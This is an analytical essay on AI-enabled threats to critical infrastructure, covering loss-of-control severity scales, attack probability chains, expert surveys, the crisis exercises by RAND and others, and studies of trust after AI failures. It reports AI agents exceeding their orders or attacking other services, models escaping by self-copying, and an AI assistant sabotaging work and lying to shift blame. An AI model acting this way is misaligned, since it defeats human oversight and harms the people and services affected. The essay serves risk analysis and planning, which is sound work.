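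Stix and colleagues placed each scenario on a graph with two axes. Severity means how many people suffer and how badly, and persistence means how hard it is to stop the harm. Both run from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in US$) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

Each extra point means about 40% more damage. The least costly scenario, at US$30 billion, scores 71, and extinction, valued at about US$550 trillion, scores 100.

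They then divided the graph into three regions. Events below US$1.4 billion, such as an AI agent's deletion of a company database, count only as "deviation". The US$1.4 billion figure is a US government threshold for national-level events, adjusted for inflation, and is almost the same as A$2 billion. Eight scenarios fall into "bounded" loss of control, in which people can still contain the harm, perhaps at great cost. The four extinction scenarios make up "strict" loss of control.

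Both axes of the graph are based on the same cost estimate, because the researchers had no separate data on persistence. Every scenario therefore falls on a diagonal line, and an attack that causes US$30 billion of damage in an hour gets the same persistence score as one that causes it over a year. Half the cost estimates are the researchers' own rough calculations. The researchers do not estimate how likely any of the scenarios is.

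Nothing on the graph falls between US$1.4 billion and US$30 billion, although the losses from Change Healthcare, CrowdStrike and NotPetya all did. The gap reflects what people choose to write about, since a scenario about uncontrolled AI will probably be dramatic. Planners therefore have few detailed examples of how AI could lead to the smaller severe incidents that other causes have already produced.

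### Estimating how often an attack becomes severe

In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit, tried to add probabilities by publishing nine models of cyberattacks that divide each attack into steps. Human experts, and language models acting as simulated experts, used AI's scores on two hacking benchmarks to estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. A computer then drew thousands of random combinations from these estimates to give a range of possible losses. In these models, AI generally made attacks more effective and let attackers reach more targets.

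The weakest step is estimating the success of real attacks from benchmark scores. Nobody has data on how often a model with a given score succeeds against a real company, so the experts had to guess, and simulated experts may make the same mistakes. A benchmark is also of little use here once the best models solve nearly all of it.

This table uses a simpler version of the same method to show which steps matter in an attack on a power or water company. All the numbers are assumptions for one country in one year, chosen only to show how the steps combine. Each percentage applies to the attackers who completed the previous step.

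| Step | Without AI agents | With AI agents | Evidence that AI changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts on utilities | 100 | 500 | Fairly strong, from tools such as ARTEX |
| Attacker gets into the office network | 20% | 40% | Strong in tests without active defenders |
| Attacker reaches operational technology | 10% | 30% | One company's laboratory tests |
| Attacker disrupts the service | 20% | 30% | Weak, as agents have only moved laboratory equipment |
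| Outage passes the "severe" threshold | 1% | 1% | None |
| **Severe incidents a year** | **0.004** | **0.18** | |

AI agents would raise the country's rate of severe incidents from about one in 250 years to one every five or six years. No single step changes by more than a factor of five, but the changes together multiply the risk by 45.

The estimated increase is probably too large, because it assumes the 400 extra attempts would threaten the same kinds of utility as the first 100. AI agents have mostly broken into badly protected organisations, and a small water company's failure cannot cause A$2 billion in losses. If all the extra attempts hit small utilities, the rate would be 0.036 a year, or once in 28 years. Defenders can also use AI, and if they halved both the chance of entry and the chance of reaching the plant, the risk would fall to a quarter of its previous level.

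Errors in the inputs also multiply. Suppose each of the five numbers could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. Even if the errors were independent and partly cancelled, the result would typically be wrong by a factor of about 12. The estimate without AI agents would then range from once in 20 years to once in 3,000 years. A government could still use the chain to decide which step to study or defend first, but the final figure is too uncertain to use as a forecast.

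Using the average attacker's chance at every step can also underestimate the risk. If one attacker in ten is highly skilled and passes each of the four steps half the time, while the rest always fail, the true chance that an attempt ends in a severe incident is 0.1 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.6%. The average chance at each step is 5%, and multiplying the four averages together gives an answer 1,000 times too small. Attackers who get as far as the control systems are more skilled than average, so estimates for the later steps should be based on their chance of success.

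The chain leaves out incidents like Change Healthcare, in which the attackers didn't need to reach any equipment. Past incidents are a better guide to these than a model. At least two cyberattacks since 2017 have passed the severe threshold by disabling IT, compared with none by manipulating equipment. If AI agents make attacks on large IT suppliers more common and nothing else changes, severe incidents of this kind should increase roughly in proportion.

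### Whether attackers still need to know the plant

Physical attacks may stay rare because each plant is different and takes time to learn. In their analysis of the attack on Ukraine's power companies, E-ISAC and SANS considered the attackers' greatest strength to be their long reconnaissance, not their tools or technical expertise. The attackers may have spent six months or more inside the companies' networks before they cut the power. Robert Lee of Dragos, who argues that talk of worst cases distracts from present harm, co-wrote the analysis.

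Even state-backed attackers have made mistakes at the last stage of an attack. An attack near Kyiv in 2016 failed to disable protective equipment, and a year later the Triton malware triggered the safety system it was meant to defeat. An attack in Poland damaged controllers at 30 sites but did not stop the turbines and solar panels. A criminal using a chatbot seems unlikely to do better than well-funded teams that had months to prepare.

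The reply is that AI can supply much of the missing knowledge. Most plants keep manuals, drawings and maintenance records on their office networks, and an agent that gets in could read them far faster than a person. In Booz Allen's laboratory, agents coped with industrial systems they had not seen before. A criminal group that could never have hired a control engineer could then attempt attacks that only states have managed so far.

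Plants are also more alike than people assume when they argue that such attacks are rare. CERT Polska found the same make of communication device at every wind and solar farm in the attack, and the attackers seem to have automated at least part of the damage. CCDCOE notes that Ukraine's grid uses technology similar to that in many other countries, which is why the 2016 malware worried people elsewhere. An attacker who learns how to disable a common controller can use that knowledge at other sites.

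How much knowledge an attacker needs depends on the goal. Switching off a substation takes fairly little, because its control system is built to do that, and staff can usually switch it back on by hand. Destroying a generator takes more, because the attacker must get past the equipment that protects it. US government researchers wrecked one by remote command in a 2007 test, but they had turned off its protection first. AI will therefore probably make short interruptions more common well before it makes long ones easy. This is somewhat reassuring, because a severe incident on the grid would require a long interruption or many short ones at the same time.

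An attacker needs some knowledge that isn't written down, such as how a particular valve sticks or which alarms the night shift ignores. An AI agent would have to learn these things by experimenting on the live plant, where a mistake can reveal the attack. Investigators found the malware at the Saudi refinery because it accidentally caused shutdowns. A government could buy the same equipment and practise on it first. AI would reduce the number of engineers it needed, but the practice would still take money and time that most criminals would rather spend on an easier target.

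## How experts rank the scenarios and what crisis exercises show

Analysts ask experts to estimate the numbers in loss models that nobody has measured. Experts rank the threats differently by likelihood than by severity. In an Australian survey published in August 2025, more experts thought harm likely from unreliable AI agents than from any other AI threat, but they expected much worse harm if people used AI to mount cyberattacks or build weapons. Crisis exercises, in which officials act out their response to an imagined emergency, are useful for finding out what officials would lack in an AI emergency, but they can't establish which threat is more likely.

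### The Australian AI Legislation Stress Test

Good Ancestors surveyed 64 experts in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law about five threats. Two were unreliable agents and agents that exceed their authority. The others were:

- open-weight misuse, in which people strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded;
- access to dangerous capabilities, in which AI helps more people carry out cyberattacks or build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
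- loss of control, in which a model escapes its developer, for example by copying itself.

The experts judged how likely each threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm (about nine deaths or A$20 million in losses) in Australia within five years. They also judged how bad the harm could be and whether existing government measures were adequate.

| Threat | Moderate or worse harm is likely | Harm would be significant or worse | Government measures are inadequate |
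|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agents | 71% | 48% | 78% |
| Open-weight misuse | 52% | 67% | 86% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 47% | 43% | 80% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% | 84% |
| Loss of control | 18% | 74% | 93% |

"Likely" means a chance of 55% or more, and "significant" harm starts at 41 deaths or A$200 million.

A minister could use the expert survey to justify concentrating on any of three threats, depending on the measure. Unreliable agents rank first for likelihood and fourth for severity, and access to dangerous capabilities is the reverse. Loss of control ranks first if only catastrophic harm counts, with 54% of the experts expecting it to cause more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in losses, compared with 42% for dangerous capabilities, 17% for open-weight misuse and 9% for unauthorised actions. The experts ranked dangerous capabilities first as a policy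 priority, according to The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025).

The percentages in the table are shares of experts, not probabilities. The experts as a group put the chance of at least moderate harm at 40–50% for dangerous capabilities and 10–20% for loss of control. Small differences in the table mean little, because if all 64 experts answered, the difference between 77% and 74% is only two people. The gap between 71% and 18% is far too large to be due to chance.

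The triage failure is a case of unreliable agents, and the attack on the water company could count as either open-weight misuse or access to dangerous capabilities. If the incidents are classified this way, the experts thought AI failures were more likely to cause some harm, but that AI-assisted attacks were more likely to cause great harm if they happened.

### Problems with the survey's numbers

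The likelihood ratings are weak evidence about severe national incidents because the threshold is low. If 1,000 small businesses each lost A$20,000 to a faulty bookkeeping agent, the total would reach A$20 million. An expert could be almost certain that such losses will occur and still think a severe incident very unlikely.

The severity ratings are hard to interpret because The Strategist describes the harm as annual. If AI mistakes killed one patient a month in each of 20 hospitals, the 240 deaths a year would count as "severe" on the Australian scale, even though there might be no single event that anyone would call an incident.

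The experts also rated "potential" severity, which some may take to mean the typical outcome and others the worst plausible one. Suppose an expert thinks dangerous capabilities have a 45% chance of causing at least moderate harm, and that one in ten of those cases would be severe. The chance of severe harm would then be 4.5%, but the expert might well rate the potential harm "severe". Combining the two answers would wrongly suggest a 45% chance of severe harm.

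The Strategist compares AI threats with the dangers in the UK's national risk assessment. It finds loss of control comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence, and places the other AI threats near attacks on critical infrastructure or large chemical, biological or nuclear attacks. But UK officials estimate the chance of malicious acts over two years, while the survey asked about five. At a constant rate, a 45% chance over five years is about 21% over two. A comparison that doesn't adjust for this makes AI misuse look roughly twice as likely as it should.

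Some of the categories are too broad for questions about critical services. "Access to dangerous capabilities" covers both hacking and biological weapons, so the 42% who expected a catastrophe may have been thinking mainly of a pathogen. Their answers don't show how much damage they expected from a cyberattack on a power grid. None of the five definitions clearly covers an AI model going offline, which is half of the triage scenario.

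The organisers also had an interest in the results. The press release, Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), used them to argue for an Australian AI Act while the governing Labor Party was divided over regulation. People who volunteer for such a survey probably worry more about AI than their colleagues do, which could inflate all the likelihoods, and especially the share who call government measures inadequate. The order of the threats should be less affected, because the case for a law would be much the same whichever threat came first.

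The survey is also out of date. The experts answered before Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign that used Claude, and almost a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They rated unauthorised agent actions the least severe of the five threats, and I expect experts would rate such actions higher today.

The ratings of government measures are also dated. The Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe* lists reviews of AI in health care and in medical device software, and makes the Department of Home Affairs, the intelligence agencies and the police responsible for mitigating the most serious risks.

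### A larger panel with a much higher threshold

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, conducted between September and November 2025. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can revise their own. 214 people completed all three rounds. Each expert rated only those of the 24 risks they knew about, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for the years 2025 to 2030.

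On average, the experts gave AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons a 21% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies carry on as they are, and a 12% chance if they take practical, cost-effective precautions. The results for dangerous AI capabilities were almost identical. For AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes, the chance fell from about 17% to 9% with the same precautions.

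In this study, "catastrophic" means more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The death threshold is 1,000 times the Australian one, but the financial threshold is only about eight times as high. A scenario could therefore reach the financial threshold much more easily than the death threshold. Even the mildest version of Lloyd's blackout scenario, at US$243 billion, would count as catastrophic.

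Severe national incidents mostly fall one level below "catastrophic". MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, classes an event as "severe" if it causes the collapse of a country's infrastructure, losses of US$100 million to US$10 billion, or between about a hundred and a million deaths. The Change Healthcare attack and the CrowdStrike outage would both fit. But the level is too wide to show how likely the experts thought an event at the lower end was. A loss of US$50 billion falls into no level, because the researchers raised the catastrophic threshold after a pilot and left a gap below it.

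The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. The researchers warn against this calculation because the risks are probably correlated, and they did not ask the experts about the combined chance. They also acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters do. The order of the risks therefore deserves more weight than the percentages.

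The ranking here also depends on the question. Over-reliance on AI and unsafe use came 20th for severity, but eighth when each expert chose the three risks that concerned them most. Cyberattacks and weapons came first on that list, chosen by 26.8% of the experts.

According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors. A water company can learn little from this ranking, because the researchers grouped utilities with shops, warehouses and transport. They grouped health care with social services, and the experts rated that category highly vulnerable to over-reliance on AI.

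Both studies place AI-assisted attacks near the top for severity, but they are not fully independent. Alexander Saeri was first author of the Delphi study and contributed to the Australian survey, while Greg Sadler led the Australian survey and co-authored the Delphi study.

### What former officials fear

For *The Big One*, Axios asked seven former officials and security experts to describe a major AI-enabled cyberattack. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, worries that attackers could cut the power and disable the backup systems. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, expects an attack on a few targets or one industry, because nobody would use up their best tools on everything at once. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, is certain that an attack of unprecedented scale will happen but doesn't know whether it will take one year or five.

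Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, described a scenario in which a foreign government that has broken into the systems behind a country's food or water loses control of its AI agent, which causes an outage the government didn't want. Chinese hackers already have access to some American infrastructure, and fear of retaliation gives their government a reason not to use it. The threat of retaliation wouldn't restrain an AI agent unless someone built that restraint in. An accident of this kind is believable because in July 2026 heavy activity by OpenAI's agents knocked out one of the company's own services.

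Nakasone's scenario also does not fit neatly into one survey category. A government starts the intrusion, which is misuse, but the agent causes the outage by exceeding its orders. Experts who rate the two threats separately could leave it out of both ratings. Axios reports that the seven tended to consider accidental escalation at least as likely as a targeted attack.

Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official and another of the seven, later explained his reasoning in more detail in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026). He argues that a shortage of experts is the main reason past cyberattacks have not had strategic effects, and that AI will ease that shortage.

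The seven prominent people who gave Axios their scenarios are useful for showing what could happen, but their answers are a poor guide to how often it would. None of them gave a probability except Hayden, who expressed certainty, and all seven have spent their careers thinking about such attacks, which may affect how likely they think the attacks are.

The advisory company Gartner has predicted that AI will cause a shutdown of critical infrastructure by 2028. It gave no probability, so planners can't tell whether it considers a shutdown nearly certain or only slightly more likely than not. Past failures offer only weak support for the prediction. AI has stopped taxis and deleted databases, but there is no well-documented case of it shutting down a country's power or water.

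### RAND's "Robot Insurgency"

RAND, a US research organisation, ran an exercise in which AI agents attack infrastructure. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, each with different players, over two months starting in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts. One run had 11 officials and no analysts, while another had one official and 11 analysts.

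Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation. The players acted as the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

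On deaths alone, the Los Angeles attack would be only "moderate" on the Australian scale. The players nevertheless discussed war, because their response depended on who they thought was behind it:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
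| AI agents that nobody controls | Work with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the agents spreading |

A government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess in the first turn could do more damage than the attack itself. The players also said they would lean towards more aggressive action if they couldn't rule out further attacks.

Once the players knew that AI agents were responsible, all four groups wanted international cooperation, including with China. They also wanted to strike back at the agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area and could wreck the control systems the players were trying to save. Some wanted a psychological analysis of the agents to find out their goals.

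The attacker was identified in the second turn, but the crisis also became much worse, so comparing the two turns can't separate the effects of these changes on players' decisions. The discussions in the first turn support the idea that identifying the attacker mattered. RAND could test this by telling some groups who the attacker was while leaving the damage unchanged. Smith and colleagues say that players in future runs may be able to attribute the attack quickly.

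The game allows a week for attribution, which is optimistic in some cases. OpenAI took about a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, even with its own logs, and the investigation in Poland took months.

### Fake emergency calls and other exercises

On 30 January 2025, Fairfax County, Virginia, and the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, held an exercise with public safety officials, federal agencies and AI experts. Reddish (2025), in *Building Resilience to AI’s Disruptions to Emergency Response*, reports that participants considered cyberattacks on emergency call centres, false information about first responders, and AI-generated calls that dispatchers could barely tell from real ones.

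Reddish, of the Center for AI Policy, asks whether a fire crew should respond to a tenth call after nine fakes. Software could screen the calls, but it would make mistakes. Suppose a call centre receives 1,000 real calls and 9,000 fakes in a day, and the software blocks 95% of the fakes and 1% of the real calls. Dispatchers would then handle 1,440 calls instead of 10,000, but ten people with real emergencies would get no help. The centre would need a quick way for rejected callers to reach a person.

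In another of Reddish's examples, which doesn't involve a flood of calls, someone clones a station officer's voice and tells a crew to take its fire engine across town for training, and then a fire breaks out near the station. Reddish suggests that crews confirm unusual orders by calling back. This takes little effort and would work against a cloned voice, but not if the attack had also taken down the phones.

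Before the exercise, 87% of the emergency responders surveyed were slightly or not at all concerned about AI disrupting their work. By the end, the great majority were much more concerned and believed such disruption could happen within six months. The exercise persuaded participants, but that doesn't show their new view was more accurate. The six months ended in July 2025, and the best-documented incidents since then do not include a flood of fake emergency calls.

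Later exercises have involved more senior people. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, members of two congressional committees played the US government in a simulated 2027 crisis over Taiwan. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations played the Chinese government. An AI opponent is easy to run many times, but training it on past operations may make it too likely to repeat them.

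### What exercises cannot show

An exercise provides no evidence about how likely its scenario is, because the designers decide what happens. In RAND's exercise, 50 people discussed rogue agents for two hours. RAND's team chose to emphasise loss of control because the harm could be so large, while acknowledging that it is unclear how loss of control might happen.

A discussion also cannot show whether a plan would work. Players can disconnect a data centre simply by saying so, but in reality someone has to find its operator, establish who has the authority to disconnect it, and find out which hospitals depend on it. An exercise in which staff switch real equipment to manual control would test the plan much better.

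The choice of players also affects what an exercise shows. The current officials RAND invited came from the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the departments of State, the Treasury and Commerce. They were well placed to discuss China, but they don't run infrastructure such as water plants. When players said they had no list of the most vulnerable infrastructure, this showed only what they themselves knew. A utility regulator might have had at least part of one.

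The RAND, Fairfax and CSIS exercises all focus on hostile acts. None covers a failure like the triage software's, although the Australian experts thought harm from unreliable agents was the most likely. An exercise about such a failure would have to begin without an explosion or an intelligence briefing. The organisers could instead give hospital managers ordinary weekly figures that show a few more heart patients dying each week, and see how long it takes someone to suspect the software and switch it off.

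### Gaps in emergency plans

RAND's facilitator convenes the committee before play begins, so the exercise skips the question of who declares an emergency. That may not matter much for a cyberattack that kills 26 people in one city, but it would matter in the triage scenario, where no single hospital would see the whole picture. The Strategist notes that Australia has regulators for AI in medical devices and in aviation, but had nobody responsible for general-purpose AI. A manager can switch off one hospital's software, but a plan would also need to name someone who can tell every hospital using the same model to switch it off, and who can get the provider to withdraw a faulty update at night.

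Before investigators know who or what caused an incident, officials can take steps that make sense whatever the cause. RAND's players suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Hospitals could similarly return to paper triage cards whether they suspect an attack or a bad update. Officials can leave harder decisions, such as whether to retaliate, until they have better evidence.

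Shutting systems down is less obviously safe. In all four runs, the players wanted to disconnect vulnerable equipment, but they doubted that the government could do it selectively and had no estimates of the side effects. These could be large, since a precautionary blackout also cuts off customers. If a shutdown cost A$2 billion and was certain to prevent an attack that would cost A$10 billion, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of an attack were above 20%.

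If staff could keep three quarters of the supply going by hand, the precaution would cost only about A$500 million and would make sense at a 5% chance. Good manual fallback therefore lets officials act earlier and on weaker evidence, and it limits the damage if they act too late. The players asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, and some wanted shutdown switches physically built into machines. Those switches would need protection, since an attacker who could reach them could cause the outage directly.

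Plans also need to include a way for people to communicate when ordinary networks are down or can't be trusted. Players in one run realised that agents as widespread as those in the scenario would probably have compromised the phone system, which they needed to coordinate with companies and allies.

Two of the four groups discussed what to tell the public, but neither group reached agreement on what people should do. Some players thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others replied that people would also destroy equipment needed for the recovery. Officials could decide what to ask of the public before a crisis and prepare messages that don't depend on knowing the cause. For example, the advice to boil water after the July 2026 attacks on American water systems was useful whoever the attacker was.

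## Surveys and experiments on trust after AI failures

Advice to the public works only if people believe the officials who give it, and an AI disaster could weaken trust in both AI and the government. In experiments, people usually think worse of an AI system after it fails, and often of other AI systems too. The evidence on whether cyberattacks reduce trust in government is mixed. Almost all of these studies used small or imaginary failures and questioned people only once, so they are a weak guide to how far trust would fall after a severe national incident, or for how long.

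### Trust before the incidents of 2026

Only 36% of Australians are willing to trust AI, although 65% expect benefits from it such as less time spent on mundane tasks, according to a University of Melbourne survey reported in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). Stockhead's *Australians less trusting of AI than most countries* reports that just 30% of Australians think the benefits outweigh the risks, the lowest share in any of the 47 countries surveyed. More than half of people across those countries are unwilling to trust AI, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025).

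In a separate survey of 933 Australians, 94% said AI should be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about one in 30 million per flight (Noetel, 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*). If 20 hospitals used AI to triage a combined 5,000 patients a day, that standard would allow about one death every 16 years. Human triage nurses almost certainly don't meet it, so an AI system could make fewer mistakes than the staff it replaced and still fall far short of what the public expects.

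The "4,000 times" in Noetel's title compares deaths in air crashes with experts' forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The comparison is an argument about future risk, not a measure of how often today's AI fails.

Only 23% of the Australians in Noetel's survey trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and 74% worry more that the government will regulate AI too little than too much. Nine in ten said that safeguards such as mandatory testing, independent audits and incident reporting would increase their trust. But people often predict their own reactions poorly, and few will ever read an audit. Announcing an audit might also raise trust regardless of the audit's quality.

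The Melbourne team collected responses between November 2024 and January 2025, and Noetel published his results in January 2026. Both surveys therefore provide a baseline for trust before the attacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026.

### Giving up on an algorithm that errs

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showed in *Algorithm Aversion* that people quickly abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. They asked participants to play a university admissions officer and predict how well real business students had done. A statistical model also predicted the students' performance. Before the main task, participants saw the model's accuracy on 15 students, their own accuracy, both or neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

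The model did better than people in all five experiments, which had 2,367 participants in total. People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's on the student task and almost twice as large on the task of ranking US states by airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Those who had seen both the model's results and human results were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them had seen it do better.

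In the first experiment, people who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's results. The difference was about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual answers vary), and in the largest experiment it was about 0.55. Seeing the human forecaster's errors, which were larger than the model's, significantly reduced confidence in the human in only one of the four experiments that tested this.

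The participants were right to lose some confidence in the model, which missed the students' true rankings by about 23 percentile points on average, but they were wrong to switch to a forecaster who was even less accurate. A hospital could make the same mistake if it dropped its triage software after one serious error without checking how often its nurses make similar ones.

Participants seemed more willing to bet on the model's forecasts over a stranger's than over their own. Staff whose judgement an AI system replaces may therefore give up on it sooner than their managers would. But the stakes in the experiments were low, since a wrong forecast cost a participant at most about a dollar and nobody was responsible for a patient.

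### When one AI's failure affects trust in others

People also draw conclusions from one AI system about another. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested this in 13 experiments with 3,724 people. In one, participants read a news story about a woman in Arkansas with cerebral palsy whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32 after the state recalculated her needs. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make mistakes in Kentucky.

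The table shows results from five of the experiments, all measured on scales from 1 to 7. The effect size is the difference between the two groups, measured in standard deviations.

| What participants rated | After an algorithm failed | After a person failed | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of mistakes in another state | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Reluctance to apply for disability benefits | 3.15 | 2.63 | 0.27 |
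| Reluctance to apply for family benefits | 3.97 | 2.93 | 0.55 |
| Reluctance to seek consumer protection | 4.36 | 3.56 | 0.52 |
| Trust in another police department | 2.52 | 4.02 | 1.13 |

An effect of 0.36 is modest. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about the algorithm would give the higher rating about 60% of the time. With an effect of 1.13, the one who had read about the algorithm would report less trust about 79% of the time.

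Specialists in computing and high-tech fields reacted much like everyone else, and scores on a 16-question test about AI made no difference. Longoni and colleagues think people react differently to algorithms and human workers because they see algorithms as more alike. When they told participants that different contractors had built the states' systems and that the systems had little in common, the gap between algorithms and people shrank from 0.89 points to 0.19, which could easily be chance. This also counts against the idea that people hold all algorithms to a higher standard, because that standard would apply to unrelated algorithms too.

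The main weakness of the comparisons in the table is that every participant read about a failure, so some of the gap may reflect what people already thought of algorithms. This matters most for the largest effect, where participants read about police using an algorithm to help prevent child abuse, a job many people might not want software to do at all. The expectation of another failure accounts for only 0.36 of the 1.50-point gap in trust, or about a quarter. The 1.13 is therefore a poor estimate of how much trust one failure destroys.

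*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) compared participants who read about wrongdoing with a group that read about none. In the wrongdoing version, an office assistant, either human or AI, deliberately installed malicious software so that it could blame the damage for its late work. In the comparison version, the assistant installed ordinary software. Participants then rated how likely the assistant and others like it were to behave immorally.

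In the second of two experiments by Manoli and colleagues, which had 684 participants, an AI assistant's wrongdoing raised the rating of how likely AIs in general are to behave immorally from 2.51 to 3.61 out of 7, an effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. A human assistant's wrongdoing barely changed the rating for humans in general, from 4.05 to 4.15. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but the term can mislead, because even after reading about the AI's sabotage, people still rated AIs in general as less likely to behave immorally than humans in general.

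"Humans in general" is also a very broad group. In the first experiment, participants rated only chatbot assistants or human personal assistants, and the wrongdoing damaged both groups' reputations by similar amounts. The evidence that one AI's behaviour affects opinions of other AIs is therefore fairly strong. Whether this effect is larger for AIs than for people seems to depend on which group of people is used for comparison. After a scandal involving one surgeon, for example, patients might well become warier of other surgeons without thinking worse of people in general.

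### Confidence in government after a cyberattack

An AI-run attack on a water company might also damage trust in the government that failed to prevent it. The best field evidence comes from a ransomware attack with no reported AI involvement. The attack disabled 30 servers at the University Hospital in Düsseldorf, Germany, on the night of 9 September 2020. The hospital sent a 78-year-old patient who needed emergency surgery to another hospital 30 kilometres away, and the patient died soon afterwards.

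About three weeks later, political scientists surveyed 707 people in the surrounding state. They compared people who knew about the attack with similar people who didn't. On a six-point scale, those who knew were 0.2 points less confident that the government could prevent future cyberattacks (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.37).

The researchers explain the 0.2-point fall in confidence in the government by saying that the attack caused both anger, which raises confidence, and dread, which lowers it by more. But their figures don't support this. Dread lowered confidence more per point, but the attack raised anger much more than it raised dread. Overall, anger added about 0.07 points and dread took away about 0.06, so the two nearly cancelled out, and almost all of the fall must have some other cause. People who follow the news closely may already have had less confidence in the government.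 The researchers adjusted for differences such as age, gender and income, but had no measure of confidence from before the attack.

By contrast, in controlled experiments reported in *The limits of cyberattacks in eroding political trust*, Matzkin, Shandler and Canetti (2024) showed simulated attacks on critical infrastructure to about 600 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel. Trust in the government's ability to protect people did not fall in any of the three countries, and in the United States it rose because the attacks made people angry.

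IGCC's *The insidious political consequences of cyberattacks*, which draws on experiments with about 10,000 people in four countries, still describes loss of trust as the hidden threat of these attacks. That may be true, but neither the experiments nor the German survey establishes it. The experiments controlled who heard about an attack, but the attacks were simulated. The German survey asked about a real attack, without that control. A single cyberattack probably has a small effect on confidence in government, and the effect may be positive if people unite against the attacker.

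People far from an attack may also react more strongly than those nearby. In *Trust at Risk*, Gomez and Shandler analysed the same 707 answers and found that political trust was highest among people living closest to the hospital. They suggest that people farther away, who have no direct experience of the attack, imagine something worse. If so, an attack on one city's water could lower trust across a country, even if the city's residents thought the authorities had coped well.

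### What makes the loss larger or smaller

Keeping a person in charge seems to help a great deal. In another experiment by Longoni and colleagues, participants learned that one state's algorithm had miscalculated disability benefits. They then rated the risk of errors in a second state at 5.39 out of 7 if an algorithm would make the final decision, and at 4.30 if an algorithm would assist a person, which was about the same as for a person working alone. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will also use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

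These results are useful to operators, but an operator could also use them to gain trust it hasn't earned. Participants in Longoni's experiment had no evidence that the person would catch any errors. A hospital could reassure patients by announcing that a nurse approves every triage score, even if the nurse has only ten seconds to review each one.

There is less evidence on how the severity of a failure affects trust. Manoli and colleagues cite an experiment in which 248 people read about car accidents and blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver, particularly if the victim died. Longoni and colleagues, however, cite research in which people reacted less negatively to a company when an algorithm, rather than a person, had caused the harm. Blame is also not the same as distrust, because people may excuse a machine that did not intend harm and still expect it to fail again.

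The effect of apparent intent is also unclear, because the AI in Manoli's story always acted deliberately when it did harm. A version with an accidental infection would have been a useful comparison. I suspect that an attack an agent started on its own, lying to people in the process, would damage trust in AI more than a faulty update that did equal harm, because the lie would make people doubt everything else the agent had reported.

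Explaining what happened may limit the damage. In the German survey, people who knew the most about the attack felt less dread than those who had only heard of it, and dread did not clearly lower their confidence. However, only 15% of those who knew of the attack were familiar with all the details, and calmer people may have read more about it. This evidence is modest, but it is probably enough to justify giving out accurate details, which takes little effort and has other benefits.

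Most research on repairing trust involves robots. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reviews studies in which detailed explanations worked better than generic ones, and explanations worked better with an apology. Other studies in that review and in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) found that a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing. Denying responsibility was also sometimes worse than staying silent.

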